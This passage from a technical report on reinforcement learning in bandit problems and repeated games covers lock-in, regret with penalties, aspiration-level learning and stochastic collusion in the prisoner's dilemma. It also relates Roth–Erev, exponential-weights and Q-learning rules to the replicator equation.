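Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Lamberton and colleagues point out that the share of black balls follows the reward-inaction rule exactly if both actions always succeed and the step on draw n is 1/(n + 2). For instance, if the first ball drawn is black, the share of black balls rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a third of the way from 1/2 to 1.

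The share of black balls converges to a random limit. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the limit is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Early draws matter most because a new ball changes the share more when the urn holds few balls. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, writes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this behaviour, and that economists call it "lock-in". They use the word more broadly than this report does, since neither colour is better and both usually remain in use.

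With constant steps, if both actions always succeed, the learner's choice probability x ends up at 0 or 1. With shrinking steps, x settles somewhere in between, because the variances of all the future steps add up to a finite amount. This also makes the learner less likely to settle on the worse action when the actions differ. If chance alone cannot bring x to 0, the better action's average advantage has time to take effect.

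A small change to the urn removes the random limit. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour, the share of each colour converges to one half, although Pemantle notes that many people expect the urn to keep a random composition or fill up with one colour. The single extra ball slightly favours the minority colour, and nothing offsets this on average.

However, the convergence is extremely slow. The average distance from one half shrinks like n^(−0.002), so halving it takes about 10^150 times as many draws. In practice, the early draws still decide the outcome. We therefore learn little from a proof that a process eventually escapes unless the proof also gives a rate.

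### Regret and small penalties

A positive chance of lock-in makes regret grow in proportion to the number of trials. Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2018), in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms*, show that after many trials n, regret is at least approximately

(p_A − p_B) × (probability of lock-in) × n.

Learners that settle on the better action lose little more, but those that settle on the worse one lose an expected p_A − p_B successes on every trial, so the average loss across all learners stays above zero. In the running example with θ = 0.1, this average is 0.2 × 0.016, or about 3 successes per thousand trials, for as long as learning continues. A smaller θ reduces the loss but never eliminates it.

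Even a small penalty for failure removes both absorbing states, so the learner can still move away from the worse action. In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès keep the reward step θ and add a penalty step ρθ, where ρ is a small positive number, that moves probability away from the chosen action after a failure.

If ρ is constant, the learner also can't settle completely on the better action. Near x = 1 in the running example, failures of action 1 lower x by an average of 0.4ρθ per trial, while successes raise it by an average of 0.2θ(1 − x). These balance when 1 − x is about 2ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and steps θ that shrink to zero, the exact resting point is 0.98. The learner then loses about 4 successes per thousand trials, slightly more than the average loss from lock-in at θ = 0.1. The penalty replaces a large loss for a few learners with a small loss for all of them, and regret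 still grows in proportion to n.

To avoid both losses, Lamberton and Pagès also let ρ shrink, but slowly enough that the penalties still have an effect. They prove that, under mild conditions, the learner then settles on the better action with probability 1, whatever the success probabilities. One suitable choice is to make both θ and ρ proportional to 1/√n. The probability of choosing the worse action then also shrinks like 1/√n, instead of at a rate that depends on how far apart the actions' success probabilities are.

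The balance near x = 1 gives an estimate of the regret. In general, 1 − x is on average about ρ(1 − p_A)/(p_A − p_B), and each choice of the worse action costs p_A − p_B. The expected loss on one trial is the product of the two, ρ(1 − p_A). The difference between the actions cancels out, because a smaller difference leads to more mistakes but makes each one cheaper. With ρ = 0.25/√n on trial n, the losses in the running example add up to about 0.2√n, apart from the cost of early learning:

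| Trials | Loss from lock-in, θ = 0.1, no penalty | Long-run loss with shrinking penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 310 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,100 | 200 |

Gadat and colleagues prove that the regret of this penalised rule is at most a constant times √n for every n, but the constant depends on how far the worse action's success probability is from 1. If the worse action almost always succeeds, a learner stuck on it rarely fails, so penalties rarely move it towards the better action.

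Their solution is to apply the small penalty after some successes too, or after every trial. A success then still moves probability toward the chosen action, but by slightly less. With this change, a single constant works for all success probabilities. For one choice of steps, they prove that regret never exceeds 31.1√(2n), or about 4,400 lost successes in 10,000 trials. The worst regret in their numerical experiments was much lower, around 0.9√n, or 90 lost successes in 10,000 trials.

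For any rule, some pair of success probabilities makes the expected regret at least √(2n)/20, or about 7 successes in 10,000 trials, so no rule can improve on the order √n for every pair. If the pair stays fixed while n grows, the regret of the best bandit rules grows only like the logarithm of n. The penalised learner's regret grows faster, because penalties keep adding to it even after the better action has become obvious. But the learner is simpler, because it uses only its choice probabilities and the trial number, without estimating either action's payoff.

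### The hot stove effect

A bad early experience can make people and organisations avoid an option, which prevents them from finding out that the experience was unrepresentative. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the "hot stove effect", after the cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They show that the habit of repeating successful actions can produce the caution and resistance to change that observers often attribute to personality or culture.

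Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5 and a risky one pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner tracks each option's average payoff and has tried each once. If the risky option paid 1, the learner tries it again, and more trials bring its average down toward 0.5. If it paid 0, the learner avoids it and keeps estimating its payoff at 0. Half the learners end up with an estimate near 0.5 and half with an estimate of 0, so on average they underrate the risky option by half.

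Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who choose an apparently inferior option less often but do not give it up completely. These learners make fewer later observations of an option they underestimate than of one they overestimate, so they correct the underestimate less.

Although reward-inaction learners have no estimates, early luck limits their later experience in a similar way. But while the cat avoids the stove because of a bad outcome, a reward-inaction learner ignores bad outcomes and drifts away from the better action because the worse one has succeeded.

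When a safe and a risky option have equal mean payoffs, Cross's rule favours neither on average. If Cross learners in the example all start at x = 0.5, half of them settle on the risky option. Early luck determines which option each learner settles on, but it does not make the group as a whole avoid risk. The bias against the risky option appears when learners judge options by estimates and stop checking the ones that look bad.

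## Aspiration levels: when a low payoff discourages an action

Under Cross's rule, a learner who earns almost nothing from an action still becomes slightly more likely to repeat it. With an aspiration level A, payoffs above A encourage the chosen action and payoffs below A discourage it. A rat that usually finds ten pellets might avoid a maze arm that holds only one, while a rat that usually finds none would go back to it.

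### The four update cases

The stimulus s measures how far a payoff u lies above or below the aspiration level:

s = (u − A)/D,

where D is the largest possible distance between a payoff and A, so s always lies between −1 and 1. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, analyse this version of Bush and Mosteller's model. With two actions, x changes as follows:

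| Chosen action | Stimulus | New x |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | s ≥ 0 | x + θs(1 − x) |
| Action 1 | s < 0 | x + θsx |
| Action 2 | s ≥ 0 | x − θsx |
| Action 2 | s < 0 | x − θs(1 − x) |

For example, if x is 0.5, θ is 0.1 and action 2 produces a stimulus of −0.4, x rises to 0.52. The same stimulus after action 1 would lower x to 0.48.

A negative stimulus takes away only a fraction of the chosen action's probability, so it can't push that probability below 0 the way a negative payoff can under Cross's rule. With θ = 0.1, even the worst stimulus, −1, lowers a probability of 0.05 only to 0.045.

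### A fixed aspiration level

Suppose payoffs can range from 0 to 1, action 1 always yields 0.9 and action 2 always yields 0.6. If the aspiration level A is 0.5, each action is encouraged whenever it is chosen. The learner then follows Cross's rule, with payoffs measured from A instead of from 0, and can settle permanently on action 2.

If A is 0.75, the payoff from action 1 always encourages it, and the payoff from action 2 always discourages it. Every trial therefore raises x, so the learner is certain to settle on action 1. But this requires A to lie between the two payoffs, which the learner doesn't know in advance.

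If A is 1, both actions always disappoint. Their stimuli are s₁ = −0.1 and s₂ = −0.4. With probability x the learner takes action 1, and x falls by θ|s₁|x. With probability 1 − x it takes action 2, and x rises by θ|s₂|(1 − x). The expected motion is therefore

θ[|s₂|(1 − x)² − |s₁|x²].

This is zero when

x/(1 − x) = √(|s₂|/|s₁|) = √4 = 2,

so the learner chooses the better action two thirds of the time. The square root appears because x affects both how often action 1 disappoints and how much probability it loses each time. Above this rest point x falls on average, and below it x rises.

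At the rest point the learner earns 0.8 per trial on average, 0.1 less than action 1 pays. Higher aspirations make this loss larger. With A = 2, the two actions fall short of the aspiration level by similar amounts, 1.1 and 1.4, so the learner chooses action 1 only 53 per cent of the time.

Because the learner never stops exploring, it can adapt if the two payoffs swap. The rest point then moves from two thirds to one third, and with θ = 0.1 the learner covers nine tenths of that distance in about 50 trials. A learner that had locked in to action 1 would keep choosing it.

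When payoffs are random, even the best action can give a payoff below the aspiration level A. In the running example, a success has payoff 1 and a failure has payoff 0, so for any A between 0 and 1, a success encourages the action just taken and a failure discourages it. The table gives the rest point of the expected motion and the average loss there.

| A | Stimulus after success | Stimulus after failure | Rest point of x | Successes lost per 1,000 trials |
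|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.83 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −1 | 0.56 | 89 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.55 | 90 |

With A = 0.5, this is the reward-penalty rule. With A = 0.01, the aspiration level acts like the small penalties that reduce regret. If θ is 0.1 and x falls close to 0, failures of action 2 keep x near 0.015, so the learner still tries action 1 about once in 65 trials.

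### What discouragement adds to the replicator equation

As θ goes to zero, the learner follows its expected motion over any limited stretch of time, as it does under Cross's rule. Let s̄₁ and s̄₂ be the mean stimuli of the two actions, and let d₁ and d₂ be their average discouragement, which counts a negative stimulus at its full size and any other as 0. The limiting equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(s̄₁ − s̄₂) + (1 − 2x)[xd₁ + (1 − x)d₂].

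The first term is the replicator equation, with stimuli in place of payoffs. The second pulls x toward one half, with a strength that depends on the learner's average disappointment. Börgers and Sarin call this effect probability matching. In the example with stimuli of −0.1 and −0.4, the two terms are +0.067 and −0.067 at x = 2/3, so they cancel.

At x = 1 the expression equals −d₁, so a learner can settle on action 1 only if that action's payoff never falls below A. If A is below every possible payoff, the second term vanishes and the limit is just the replicator equation, but the risk of lock-in returns.

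### Aspirations that follow payoffs

A learner that doesn't know the possible payoffs could adjust its aspiration level with experience. A simple rule is

new A = (1 − h)A + hu,

where h, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the aspiration level follows payoffs. Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, found that adjustment toward experienced payoffs can improve long-run performance, because it can prevent the learner from being dissatisfied with even its best action.

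For example, suppose action 1 yields 0.9, action 2 yields 0.6, A starts at 1 and h is 0.1. While the learner chooses action 1 two thirds of the time, A moves toward the average payoff of 0.8 and falls below 0.9 after about seven trials. From then on, the payoff of 0.9 encourages action 1 and the payoff of 0.6 discourages action 2, so x rises toward 1.

Adjustment also helps if A starts too low. Suppose A starts at 0, x at 0.5, and the learner happens to choose only action 2. As A rises toward 0.6, action 2 becomes less and less encouraging. With θ = h = 0.1, x never falls below 0.27 during this run, so the learner is certain to try action 1 eventually. Its payoff of 0.9 then raises A above 0.6, and action 2 becomes disappointing.

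But Börgers and Sarin also found that moving aspirations create matching effects, which keep the learner from maximising its expected payoff. In the running example, A follows the average success rate. If θ and h are both small, A settles near 0.52 and x near 0.60, almost exactly where the reward-penalty rule leads. The learner loses about 81 successes per thousand trials, whereas a learner that kept A fixed at 0.01 would lose only 4. Moving aspirations work well with the steady payoffs because the best action stops disappointing the learner. When payoffs are random and the aspiration level is near the average, every failure disappoints the learner, even when it chose the best action.

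In this model, a high A makes choices more even, but people may not respond to high aspirations this way. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration–Exploitation* reports bandit experiments in which subjects with a high assigned aspiration level exploited more than those with a moderate one, and explored more narrowly when they did explore. This result is evidence against the simple idea that dissatisfaction leads to wider search. It does not rule out aspiration-based updating, because an assigned target may also affect more than a person's response to the last payoff, such as how they plan.

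### Learners that forget

Forgetting can also keep a learner from settling on the best action. In *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, an agent makes choices at one rate and forgets past rewards at another. It chooses each action with probability roughly proportional to the rewards it remembers from that action.

Suppose such an agent also gives each action a small fixed weight, so that it never rules one out. If it forgets much faster than it makes new choices, it remembers only the rewards from its current action. In the running example, it then remembers 1.5 times as many successes when using action 1 as when using action 2, so it is two thirds as likely to switch away from action 1 as from action 2. It therefore spends 60 per cent of its time on action 1, which is matching without an aspiration level. If it makes many choices before its memories fade, it remembers rewards from both actions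 and chooses the better one more often.

*Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) studies agents who recall a random subset of their experiences and form beliefs from it, so a reminder of an old experience can change what they do. A Bush–Mosteller learner does not store individual experiences. The paper shows that limited memory can explain why choices remain random and why people respond too weakly to large samples.

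### Cooperation by chance in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, Cross learners with small steps move toward mutual defection, as they did in the pricing game, but aspirations can change this. In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache simulated pairs of Bush–Mosteller learners in a game where each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. With an aspiration level of A = 2, the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 give stimuli of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

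Mutual defection disappoints both players, so both become more likely to cooperate. If both happen to cooperate in the same round, each earns 3 and becomes more likely to cooperate again. A long enough run of such rounds makes them almost certain to cooperate. Flache and Macy (2002) call this "stochastic collusion", because the players reach cooperation by a random walk rather than planning. They found that the Roth–Erev model, in which a player keeps a score for each action, also predicts this outcome.

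This result depends on the aspiration level. A pair of actions can repeat forever only if both players earn more than A from it, which gives four cases when both have the same A:

| Aspiration level | Outcomes that can repeat forever |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four |
| Between 0 and 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Between 1 and 3 | Both cooperate |
| Above 3 | None |

Izquierdo and colleagues proved in 2007 that most such pairs converge to one of these outcomes if any exists. If several exist, players who start with a positive probability of choosing each action could reach any of them. If none exists, the players keep fluctuating, and their long-run distribution does not depend on where they started. With A = 2, the players are therefore certain to end up cooperating, although each would earn more in any single round by defecting.

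### Why the short run and the long run differ

The expected motion leads somewhere quite different. Let both players cooperate with probability p. If they start with the same p, every outcome changes it by the same amount for both, so they stay equal. Averaging over the four outcomes gives an expected motion of

θ(1 − p)[0.5(1 − p)² − 1.5p²].

The expected change in p is zero at p = 1 and when (1 − p)/p = √3, or p = 0.37. At this second rest point, each player cooperates in 37 per cent of rounds and earns an average of 1.73 per round, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation. From any other value below 1, even one close to 1, p moves toward 0.37 on average.

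With p = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, both players cooperate with probability 0.81, which raises p to 0.925. Exactly one defects with probability 0.18, which lowers p to 0.45 for both. The average change is −0.06, even though p is much more likely to rise than fall, because the rare defections cause large falls. Defections become rarer as p approaches 1, and may eventually stop. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that players in this position have about a 44 per cent chance of cooperating in every later round.

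The time this takes depends on θ. In 1,000 simulations that started at p = 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues found:

| Step size | Rounds played | Typical probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 512 | Close to 1 |
| 1/16 | 2,097,152 | Around 0.37 |

With θ = 1/16, one round of mutual cooperation raises p so little that the players need a very long run of lucky rounds to escape. Starting from p = 0.37, the chance that they cooperate in every round is about one in 700 if θ is 1/2 and less than one in 10²¹ if θ is 1/16. Mutual defection also raises p, so players can escape by less direct routes, but all of these routes are unlikely when the steps are small.

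A slow pair therefore follows the differential equation toward 0.37, stays near there for a very long time, and eventually moves to permanent cooperation. The equation describes the first two stages well but gives the wrong final outcome. The players end up doing better than it predicts, whereas in a bandit problem under the reward-inaction rule, the same kind of error means that some learners lock in to the worse action.

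Macy and Flache sometimes found that every pair in their simulations had locked in to mutual cooperation. But in the model, a probability never reaches exactly 1 in a finite number of rounds. Izquierdo and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a simulation that reaches 1 has departed from the model, perhaps because the computer rounds its numbers.

Chance also helps other kinds of learner to cooperate, such as the agents in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), which estimate the value of each action and take into account what both players did in the last round. Wang, Li and Ma found that remembering more rounds increased cooperation among learners who responded to both players' past actions, but reduced it among those who responded only to the other player's.

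### Mistakes

Occasional mistakes prevent cooperation from becoming permanent. Suppose each player takes the wrong action once in a thousand rounds, so that a pair makes a mistake about every 500 rounds. With θ = 0.5, a single mistaken defection lowers both players' probability of cooperating from nearly 1 to about 0.5. They usually return to cooperation quickly, but in the simulations with θ = 0.25, they usually took much longer.

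When several outcomes can last, mistakes also affect which one does. With A = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.9, players who make no mistakes end up cooperating about 70 per cent of the time and defecting about 30 per cent. With rare mistakes, the simulations favoured mutual defection in the long run. Near mutual cooperation, one player's mistake gives the other a payoff of 0, which discourages cooperation. Near mutual defection, a player who cooperates by mistake earns 0 and goes back to defecting, while the other earns 4 and becomes even more likely to defect. Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, concludes from such cases that the most stable outcomes are usually those where deviating hurts the player who deviates but not the others.

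But if aspirations change, a mistake can lead players out of mutual defection. Tanabe and Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, use payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Two players who start with low aspirations find mutual defection satisfactory, and their aspirations rise toward 2. The next table shows what follows a mistake by player 1 if h is 0.1 and players switch actions after any disappointing payoff. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and player 1's action comes first.

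| Round | Actions | Payoffs | Aspirations after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (mistake), D | 0, 5 | 1.80, 2.30 |
| 2 | D, D | 2, 2 | 1.82, 2.27 |
| 3 | D, C | 5, 0 | 2.14, 2.04 |
| 4 | D, D | 2, 2 | 2.12, 2.04 |
| 5 | C, C | 4, 4 | 2.31, 2.23 |

By round 4 both aspirations are above 2, so mutual defection disappoints both players and they switch together. This happens only if the adjustment rate h is below about 0.184. With faster adjustment, the payoff of 0 in round 3 lowers player 2's aspiration below 2, so player 2 becomes content with mutual defection again.

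Tanabe and Masuda then let aspirations and adjustment speeds evolve in a simulated population of 500 players. They found that, under a wide range of conditions, an initially uncooperative population became cooperative only if aspirations adjusted over time.

Other theories of moving aspirations also lead to cooperation. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, require aspirations to be consistent with players' long-run average payoffs. Later work in this tradition found that mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome, although Izquierdo and colleagues note that this work assumes an extra bias toward repeating the latest action, which Macy and Flache's learners lack. In Dixon (2000), firms in many separate markets all aspire to the average profit in the economy, which pushes the firms in each market toward collusion under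 fairly general assumptions.

### Conditional cooperation in people

In experiments on social dilemmas, many people cooperate more when others in their group have just cooperated, a pattern researchers call conditional cooperation. In some experiments, only people who had just cooperated themselves showed it. Those who had just defected ignored what the others had done, or cooperated slightly less after others cooperated more. Researchers call this version moody conditional cooperation.

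Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, showed that learners who see only their own payoffs can produce the same pattern, so it does not require people to watch the others and follow a rule about how to respond. They simulated 100 players on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection 1, lone defection 5 and lone cooperation 0. Each player chose one action for all four neighbours, received the average payoff and updated by the four cases above. In this version the stimulus is tanh[β(u − A)], an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, where β sets how sensitive the player is to payoffs. Players took the wrong action 20 per cent of the time.

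Suppose A is 0.5, β is 0.4 and a player's intended probability of cooperating is 0.5. The next round's intended probability depends on the player's action and on the neighbours:

| Player's last action | No neighbour cooperated | All four cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Defected | 0.40 | 0.03 |

When neighbours cooperate, their cooperation reinforces whichever action a player just took, since a cooperator gets a good payoff and a defector gets an even better one. Across the simulated population, the effect on defectors was much weaker, so their later cooperation stayed roughly constant or fell slightly as their neighbours cooperated more. Players who had just cooperated also tended to have a higher probability of cooperating to begin with.

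Ezaki and colleagues found the moody pattern when A was between 0 and 1 and β was not too small. Players with A in this range are satisfied with mutual defection. The pattern disappeared when A was 2, which is between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Macy and Flache's learners escape from defection when A is between those two payoffs. The aspirations that best reproduce how people respond to one another therefore differ from those that best explain how they could learn to cooperate.

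Horita, Takezawa and colleagues tested the model on people in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017). Participants in groups of four played 20 rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator paid to benefit all three others. In the public goods game, each person contributed up to 25 units to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Some participants kept the same partners throughout, while others had new partners every round. All participants saw everyone's decisions and payoffs from the previous round, and together they made 4,000 decisions.

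Cooperation declined over time in both games and was higher with fixed partners. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, cooperation rose with the number of others who had cooperated, even among people who had just defected. This differs from the moody pattern in earlier experiments and in the 2016 simulations. Neither pattern appeared in the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners.

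Horita and colleagues compared four models: a conditional rule that responds only to the others' last actions, a moody rule that also includes the person's own last action, the Bush–Mosteller model with a fixed A, and the Roth–Erev model. They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The models with the best scores were:

| Game | Fixed partners | Changing partners |
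|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Roth–Erev | Bush–Mosteller |
| Public goods game | Moody rule | Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev |

The purely conditional rule did worst of the four in every case. The moody rule and the two learning models had similar prediction errors, except in the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, where the learning models did better. A fifth model, in which people keep changing their contributions in whatever direction has just raised their payoff, fitted the public goods data worse than all the others.

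The fitted aspiration level was below the smallest possible payoff in both games, so every payoff in the fitted model encouraged people to repeat their last action. The fitted model is therefore close to Cross's rule, and its good fit supports reinforcement by payoffs but gives no evidence that people compare payoffs with an aspiration level. In the 2016 simulations, an aspiration level this low had mostly removed the moody pattern, yet simulations with the parameters fitted in 2017 reproduced the participants' behavior.

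Lasting differences between people could also explain part of the result. If some people are more cooperative than others, those who cooperated in the last round will be more likely to cooperate in the next, even if nobody learns anything. Participants who cooperated more in one game tended to contribute more in the other; the correlation was 0.28 with fixed partners and 0.58 with changing ones. The same problem arose with Solomon and Wynne's dogs.

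In network experiments by Rand and colleagues, fixed neighbours increased cooperation only when its benefits were large compared with the number of neighbours. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated 100 Bush–Mosteller learners around a ring, where a cooperator pays 1 to give each neighbour a benefit. With two neighbours and a benefit of 6, players cooperated more if they kept the same neighbours than if their positions changed every round. With a benefit of 2, it made little difference. Both results agree with the experiments. The main simulations used an aspiration level of A = 1, above the payoff of 0 for mutual defection. A fairly wide range of levels gave the same result when the benefit was 6, but the model's success still depends partly on the freedom to choose A separately for each experiment.

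An experiment with sudden losses provides stronger evidence that bad outcomes discourage actions. Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026), in *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, had groups of four play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which damage struck at random and cooperation reduced either its probability or its size. After damage, defectors were more likely to switch to cooperation and cooperators were less likely to continue. When no damage occurred, people tended to repeat their previous action. The four update cases predict this pattern if the payoff is below the aspiration level after damage and above it otherwise. Köke and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, in which people look back and judge whether they chose the right strategy. Such a person might also consider what the other action would have earned, which a Bush–Mosteller learner never does.

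## Other learning rules that lead to the replicator equation

Learners that keep a score for each action can also follow the replicator equation on average, although some of the best-known ones follow a different equation that looks similar. Rules that share the equation can still treat a rarely chosen action differently, so only some of them can lock in to one action.

### Roth–Erev learning

In the 1990s the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used a simple scoring rule to explain how people learn to play games in the laboratory. Each action i has a positive score q_i, and the learner chooses it with probability x_i = q_i/Q, where Q is the sum of all the scores. The learner then adds the payoff u to the score of the action it chose, which gives

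new x_i = x_i + [u/(Q + u)](1 − x_i).

This is Cross's rule with 1/(Q + u) in place of θ. If two actions each have a score of 1, a success raises the chosen action's probability from 0.5 to 0.67. If they each have a score of 50, a success raises it only to 0.505.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, Ianni (2002) describes the scores as coloured balls in an urn, with each payoff adding more balls. As in Pólya's urn, early events matter most, which agrees with the common finding that people improve fastest at the start. Rescaling the urn after every round to keep the total constant would stop the steps from shrinking and make the learner resemble Cross's.

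Ed Hopkins showed in 2002 that the expected change in x_i per trial is approximately x_i(ū_i − ū)/Q. This is the replicator equation with time advancing by 1/Q per trial, so the learner follows the replicator path more and more slowly as Q grows.

The Roth–Erev learner's steps shrink fast enough to prevent lock-in, which not all shrinking steps do. Suppose a learner in the running example, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, keeps choosing action 2, the worse one. Its total score grows by about 0.4 per trial, so after n trials its step size is about 1/(0.4n). This is the largest safe schedule that Lamberton and colleagues found for the reward-inaction rule, and the Roth–Erev learner reaches it without knowing the success probabilities.

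According to Hopkins and Posch, Alan Beggs proved in 2002 that a Roth–Erev learner facing a fixed environment cannot converge to a worse action. They add that statisticians had proposed the same rule in 1998 for assigning patients to treatments. A ball drawn at random from an urn determines each patient's treatment, and each success adds a ball of that treatment's colour. To prove that the best treatment takes over, the statisticians treated the balls as a population in which each ball reproduces at a rate equal to its treatment's success probability.

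This picture also shows how fast learning proceeds. In the running example, the two colours grow like e^(0.6t) and e^(0.4t), so the probability of choosing the worse action shrinks like n^(−1/3). Halving that probability takes eight times as many trials, and regret grows like n^(2/3).

Brian Arthur's variant of the rule rescales the scores so that their total grows at a preset rate. If that rate is too low, the steps are too large and the learner can lock in. Hopkins and Posch used this variant as an example of lock-in with shrinking steps. They proved that if every score starts above 0, the original Roth–Erev rule has no chance of settling at a rest point that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

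In a game, each player has a separate total, so a player who has earned more takes smaller steps. The corresponding equation, known as the adjusted or Maynard Smith version, divides each player's motion by that player's average payoff. In matching pennies, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which the ordinary replicator equation conserves, rises under the adjusted equation, so the players spiral in toward equilibrium. Beggs proved that Roth–Erev players do approach equilibrium in constant-sum games such as matching pennies, whereas Cross learners drift away from it.

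### Exponential weights

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, start from a rule in which probability depends exponentially on past payoffs. Let y_i be the total payoff that action i would have earned so far. The learner chooses it with probability

x_i = e^(y_i)/Σ e^(y_j).

Taking logarithms gives ln x_i = y_i − ln Σ e^(y_j). Since y_i grows at rate ū_i, differentiating both sides gives

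(1/x_i)dx_i/dt = ū_i − Σ x_jū_j = ū_i − ū,

which is the replicator equation. The weights e^(y_i) grow just like the competing types in a population.

In this version, the learner must know the payoffs of actions it did not choose. In a bandit problem, it can instead add θu/x_i to the score of the chosen action and nothing to the others. An action the learner chooses one time in ten gets ten times the credit each time, so its score grows at the same average rate as it would if the learner saw every payoff.

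If θ is small compared with x_i, adding θu/x_i to action i's score changes the probabilities in almost the same way as Cross's rule. The probability of action i rises by about x_i(1 − x_i) · θu/x_i = θu(1 − x_i).

The two rules differ when x_i is small. With x = 0.01 and θ = 0.1, a success on action 1 raises the probability of choosing it to 0.109 for a Cross learner but to 0.996 for an exponential-weights learner. Both can still lock in, because each success of action 2 multiplies the odds of choosing action 1 by about 0.9. The chance of ever trying action 1 again can therefore vanish before a success on it produces the large correction.

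The exponential formula also gives the probabilities that maximise the expected score minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. The penalty is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of randomness. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that other penalties lead to other equations. With a penalty based on squared probabilities, x_i changes at a rate equal to ū_i minus the unweighted average payoff of the actions in use. An inferior action can then disappear in a finite time, whereas under the replicator equation its probability only approaches zero.

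### Q-learning and the entropy term

Q-learning estimates the value of each action. In the simplest form, the learner moves its estimate v_i toward each payoff u it receives from action i, so that new v_i = v_i + θ(u − v_i). Under the softmax rule, it then chooses action i with probability proportional to e^(v_i/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more equal, so the learner explores more.

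Suppose all the estimates adjust at the same average speed. Standard Q-learning does not satisfy this condition, because it updates only the chosen action, but a "frequency-adjusted" version corrects for how often the learner chooses each one. Substituting the changing estimates into the softmax formula and rescaling time gives

dx_i/dt = x_i(ū_i − ū) + τx_i(−ln x_i − H),

where H = −Σ x_j ln x_j is the entropy of the learner's choices.

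The first term is the replicator equation. The second raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. As x_i approaches 0, −ln x_i grows without limit, so the entropy term eventually outweighs any disadvantage in payoff. With two actions and a payoff difference d, the log odds z = ln(x/(1 − x)) change at rate

dz/dt = d − τz.

Here z settles at d/τ, whereas under the replicator equation it grows forever. The next table gives the result for the running example, where d = 0.2. The last column is the smallest probability either action can have while both estimates lie between 0 and 1.

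| τ | Rest point of x | Successes lost per 1,000 trials | Smallest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 54 | 1 in 149 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 24 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 4 | 1 in 485 million |

A fixed temperature therefore prevents permanent lock-in, but at a low temperature a learner could take a very long time to correct a badly wrong estimate.

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) uses an equation of the same form to describe learners whose scores fade with time. Fading limits how far apart the scores can grow, but it does not always make play settle down. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where scores faded slowly, play reached the equilibrium, cycled or stayed chaotic, depending on the payoffs for ties.

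Mistakes also keep actions in use. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) add mistakes to both Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev learning. If a learner with two actions switches to the other by mistake at rate μ, the replicator equation gains the term μ(1 − 2x). In the running example, μ = 0.01 moves the rest point from 1 to about 0.95. Chakraborty and colleagues found that mistakes can make chaotic play converge, but can also cause chaos and cycles.

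### Exploration when the game itself changes

In stochastic games, players' actions can also change the game they face next. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study learners with separate choice probabilities for each state of such a game. These learners estimate an action's long-run value, including its effect on later states, and adjust their probabilities much more slowly than their estimates. In each state, the probabilities follow the replicator equation plus the entropy term, with long-run values in place of payoffs.

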